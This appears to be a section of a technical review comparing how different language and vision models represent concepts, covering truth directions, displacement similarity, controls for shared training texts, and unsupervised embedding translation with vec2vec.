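In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared how 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters represent truth in 33 categories of fact, such as a country's official language or a product's manufacturer. For each category, Vicidomini took pairs of sentences that differed only in the final word, which made one true and the other false, and found the main direction along which the model's activations differed. The cosines between these directions show, for instance, whether truth about languages lies along a similar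 direction to truth about manufacturers. Noise in each model's table of cosines makes models look less alike than they are, so Vicidomini corrected for it when comparing the tables.

Vicidomini measured the reliability of each model's table by rebuilding it from new samples of facts and correlating the versions. If one model's table has a reliability of 0.80 and another's has 0.90, noise limits the expected correlation between them to √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85, even if the underlying geometry is identical. Dividing the observed correlation by this limit gives the corrected agreement. The calculation used only categories where both models could distinguish true statements from false ones reasonably well.

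Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.798 after correction. The average was 0.861 within families and 0.786 across them. Vicidomini gives a standard error of 0.020 for the difference, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 13 of them. Ten of the 15 within-family pairs are between Qwen models, including a base model and its tuned version, whose agreement was 0.983. The higher average within families therefore comes partly from comparing versions of the same network, rather than separately trained networks with a common design.

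The same problem affects Jeong's highest correlation between families' tuned models. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of a Llama 3.1 model and then training the result to imitate larger models, so its similarity to Llama 3.1 is weak evidence that a family's architecture or training recipe produces a characteristic geometry.

However, imitating a larger model does not explain the agreement across families. OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama, which were trained without a teacher model, agreed with the other models more on average than the two Llama 3.2 models or Gemma-2-2b. Two mixture-of-experts models also had levels of agreement within the normal range.

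### The direction from one concept to another

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared the step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog". They represented ImageNet categories by averages over their members in 25 vision models and 19 language models. For each pair of models, they reduced both spaces to 500 dimensions, whitened them so that every direction had equal variance, and used 10,000 matched concepts to find the best rotation from one space to the other. They then tested the rotation on other concepts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are concept i's positions in the two aligned spaces, the displacement similarity is

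cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ).

The average was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision and a language model. For individual images and captions, the corresponding averages were 0.73, 0.45 and 0.31.

Shang and colleagues also calculated a looser measure, cos(aᵢ − bᵢ, aⱼ − bⱼ), which tests whether the offset between the two models is the same for different inputs. It was between 0.87 and 0.96, even for networks with random weights. Suppose two networks place their points in unrelated patterns, one around (0, 0) and the other around (100, 0). The offset is then close to (−100, 0) for every input, so the score is nearly 1 even though the networks share no relations. The two centres cancel out in the displacement similarity, which was near zero for random networks.

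The high displacement similarities support shared features or subspaces more than shared angles. Shang and colleagues call their alignment rigid because it uses only a rotation, but whitening has already changed the angles in each space, so the similarities don't directly show that the models' original angles agree. Whitening followed by the best rotation lines up the same pairs of directions as SVCCA, and the average displacement similarity should be close to the average correlation that SVCCA reports. Like SVCCA, the procedure can undo the shear described in the opening section.

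The score also depends on how many dimensions the researchers keep. For individual images, the similarity between vision models rose from 0.45 with 500 dimensions to 0.69 with 20. Shang and colleagues also split the concepts at random instead of holding out whole groups, such as all the dog breeds, so the test concepts may be closely related to those used to find the rotation.

They also report that positions agree less than displacements, with a similarity of 0.36 between language models. But they added each model's average activation back before comparing positions, and this average cancels in displacements. Without the average, the two measures should be about equal in whitened spaces, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between the models' averages.

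### Does the agreement come from the texts?

In most of these comparisons, every model is given the same texts, and researchers choose the contrasts in advance. In the work of Scherbakov and colleagues, a language model also wrote each story. If that model usually makes kind characters honest, every model that can recognise both qualities will have a positive cosine between its vectors for kindness and honesty.

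Untrained networks are one useful control. Shang and colleagues found near-zero similarity in untrained networks, which is good evidence that their displacement similarities depend on training. But Usama and Chang found that untrained language models agreed more than trained ones when measured by CKA and neighbour overlap. Whitening may explain the difference, because it gives 500 directions equal weight, while CKA and neighbour overlap depend mostly on the few directions with the most variance. A control result for one measure therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. Neither the comparison of 1,036 concepts nor the one of 21 emotions includes untrained networks.

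Vicidomini used early layers as a control. At block 2, the average agreement between models was only 0.03, so the models do not simply inherit the arrangement of fact categories from their word vectors. A second control, at the embeddings, is less informative because Vicidomini took activations at the full stop that ended every sentence. Before the first block, true and false sentences have identical activations there, so no arrangement could exist. Even the control at block 2 shows only that the models need several layers to compute the arrangement. Deep layers could still agree because the texts combine the same meanings for every model.

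Changing the wording tests whether the table depends on details of the texts. When Vicidomini removed the full stop, so that the activation came from the answer itself, the overall truth direction turned by more than 60°, but the old and new tables of categories still correlated at 0.775. For the two most reliable models, using the same sample of facts instead of different samples raised the agreement by only 0.035.

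In the stories used by Scherbakov and colleagues, word counts alone distinguished the two sides of a typical pair almost perfectly. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns such as "thing" and computed the vectors again. Eight of the new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, and the lowest was 0.78. The vectors therefore depend on more than a few distinctive words, but the test left the plots and characters unchanged. A table of cosines between the word-count vectors would be a useful further baseline because it depends only on the texts.

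Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested whether meaningful context matters. They placed about 300 words in short prompts, such as one about a typical situation involving the word, and compared 23 base models. When they scrambled which words appeared in which positions, agreement between the models was much lower. Agreement between the models was also higher than their agreement with the co-occurrence embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe. Neither a shared word list nor simple co-occurrence statistics therefore seems enough to explain the agreement, though the comparison with Word2Vec and GloVe is weaker evidence because these methods cannot use the prompt.

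Hu and colleagues also measured how each word's activation moved when they replaced a neutral prompt with a more specific one. They predicted a word's movement in a second model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, weighting each by how similar its movement was to the predicted word's in the first model. This worked better than using shuffled weights or random vectors in all three target models and at all three depths they tested. The relations among word movements in one model therefore contain usable information about those in another, though all the models again read the same prompts.

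None of these controls separates the angles between the network's features from the way the texts combine those features. Researchers could separate them by writing stories in which kind characters are honest exactly as often as cruel ones, and balancing other traits in the same way. If the cosine between kindness and honesty then fell to zero in every model, the earlier agreement would have come from the stories. If the cosine stayed positive and similar across models, that would be much better evidence of shared geometry.

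### Aligning two models without matched examples

Another approach is to give the models different texts and test whether relations alone are enough to align their spaces. In the example at the start of this section, suppose we know the three vectors in each model but not their names. Honesty has cosines of 0.6 and 0 with the other two, kindness has 0.6 and −0.8, and arrogance has 0 and −0.8. Each pair of cosines is different, so we can use them to match the vectors between models. This works only if the relations are irregular as well as shared between models. It would fail for three vectors at 120° to each other, where every cosine is −½.

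Researchers first did this with word vectors for different languages. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts that they found a rotation from one language's vectors to another's without any translated pairs, and that it was accurate enough to translate words. This is evidence against the objection about shared texts, because the two sets of vectors came from text in different languages.

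Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea to models that embed whole texts. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings between two models through a common space. Training uses no texts embedded by both models. It adjusts the translation so that the translated embeddings are hard to distinguish from the second model's real ones, and so that translating them back recovers the originals.

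The results below are for one translation into the space of GTR, an embedding model based on the language model T5. The test used questions and passages from the same collection as the training data, in batches of 8,192 texts. The rank is the average position of the correct text when the texts in a batch are sorted by similarity to the translated embedding, so random guessing would give a rank of about 4,100.

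| Method | Average cosine with the true embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

Optimal transport, which matches two clouds of points at the lowest total cost, almost never identified the right text. Its average cosine was still 0.70, probably because all the embeddings in GTR's space share a large component. The 99% retrieval rate that Jha and colleagues report is therefore much stronger evidence than the cosine of 0.80. It would be hard to achieve unless the two models arranged texts in similar and distinctive ways.

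This success still leaves several explanations for the similarity. The two models' texts were different but came from the same collection, so they covered the same topics in similar proportions. Embedding models also learn a similar task, placing texts with related meanings close together, and ordinary language models may share less structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that non-linear maps like the one in vec2vec can make it unclear whether two spaces already shared a structure or the map imposed it. A successor, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which have much less freedom to impose structure. But even a linear map can change angles unless it is a rotation, so the angles in the original spaces need a separate comparison.
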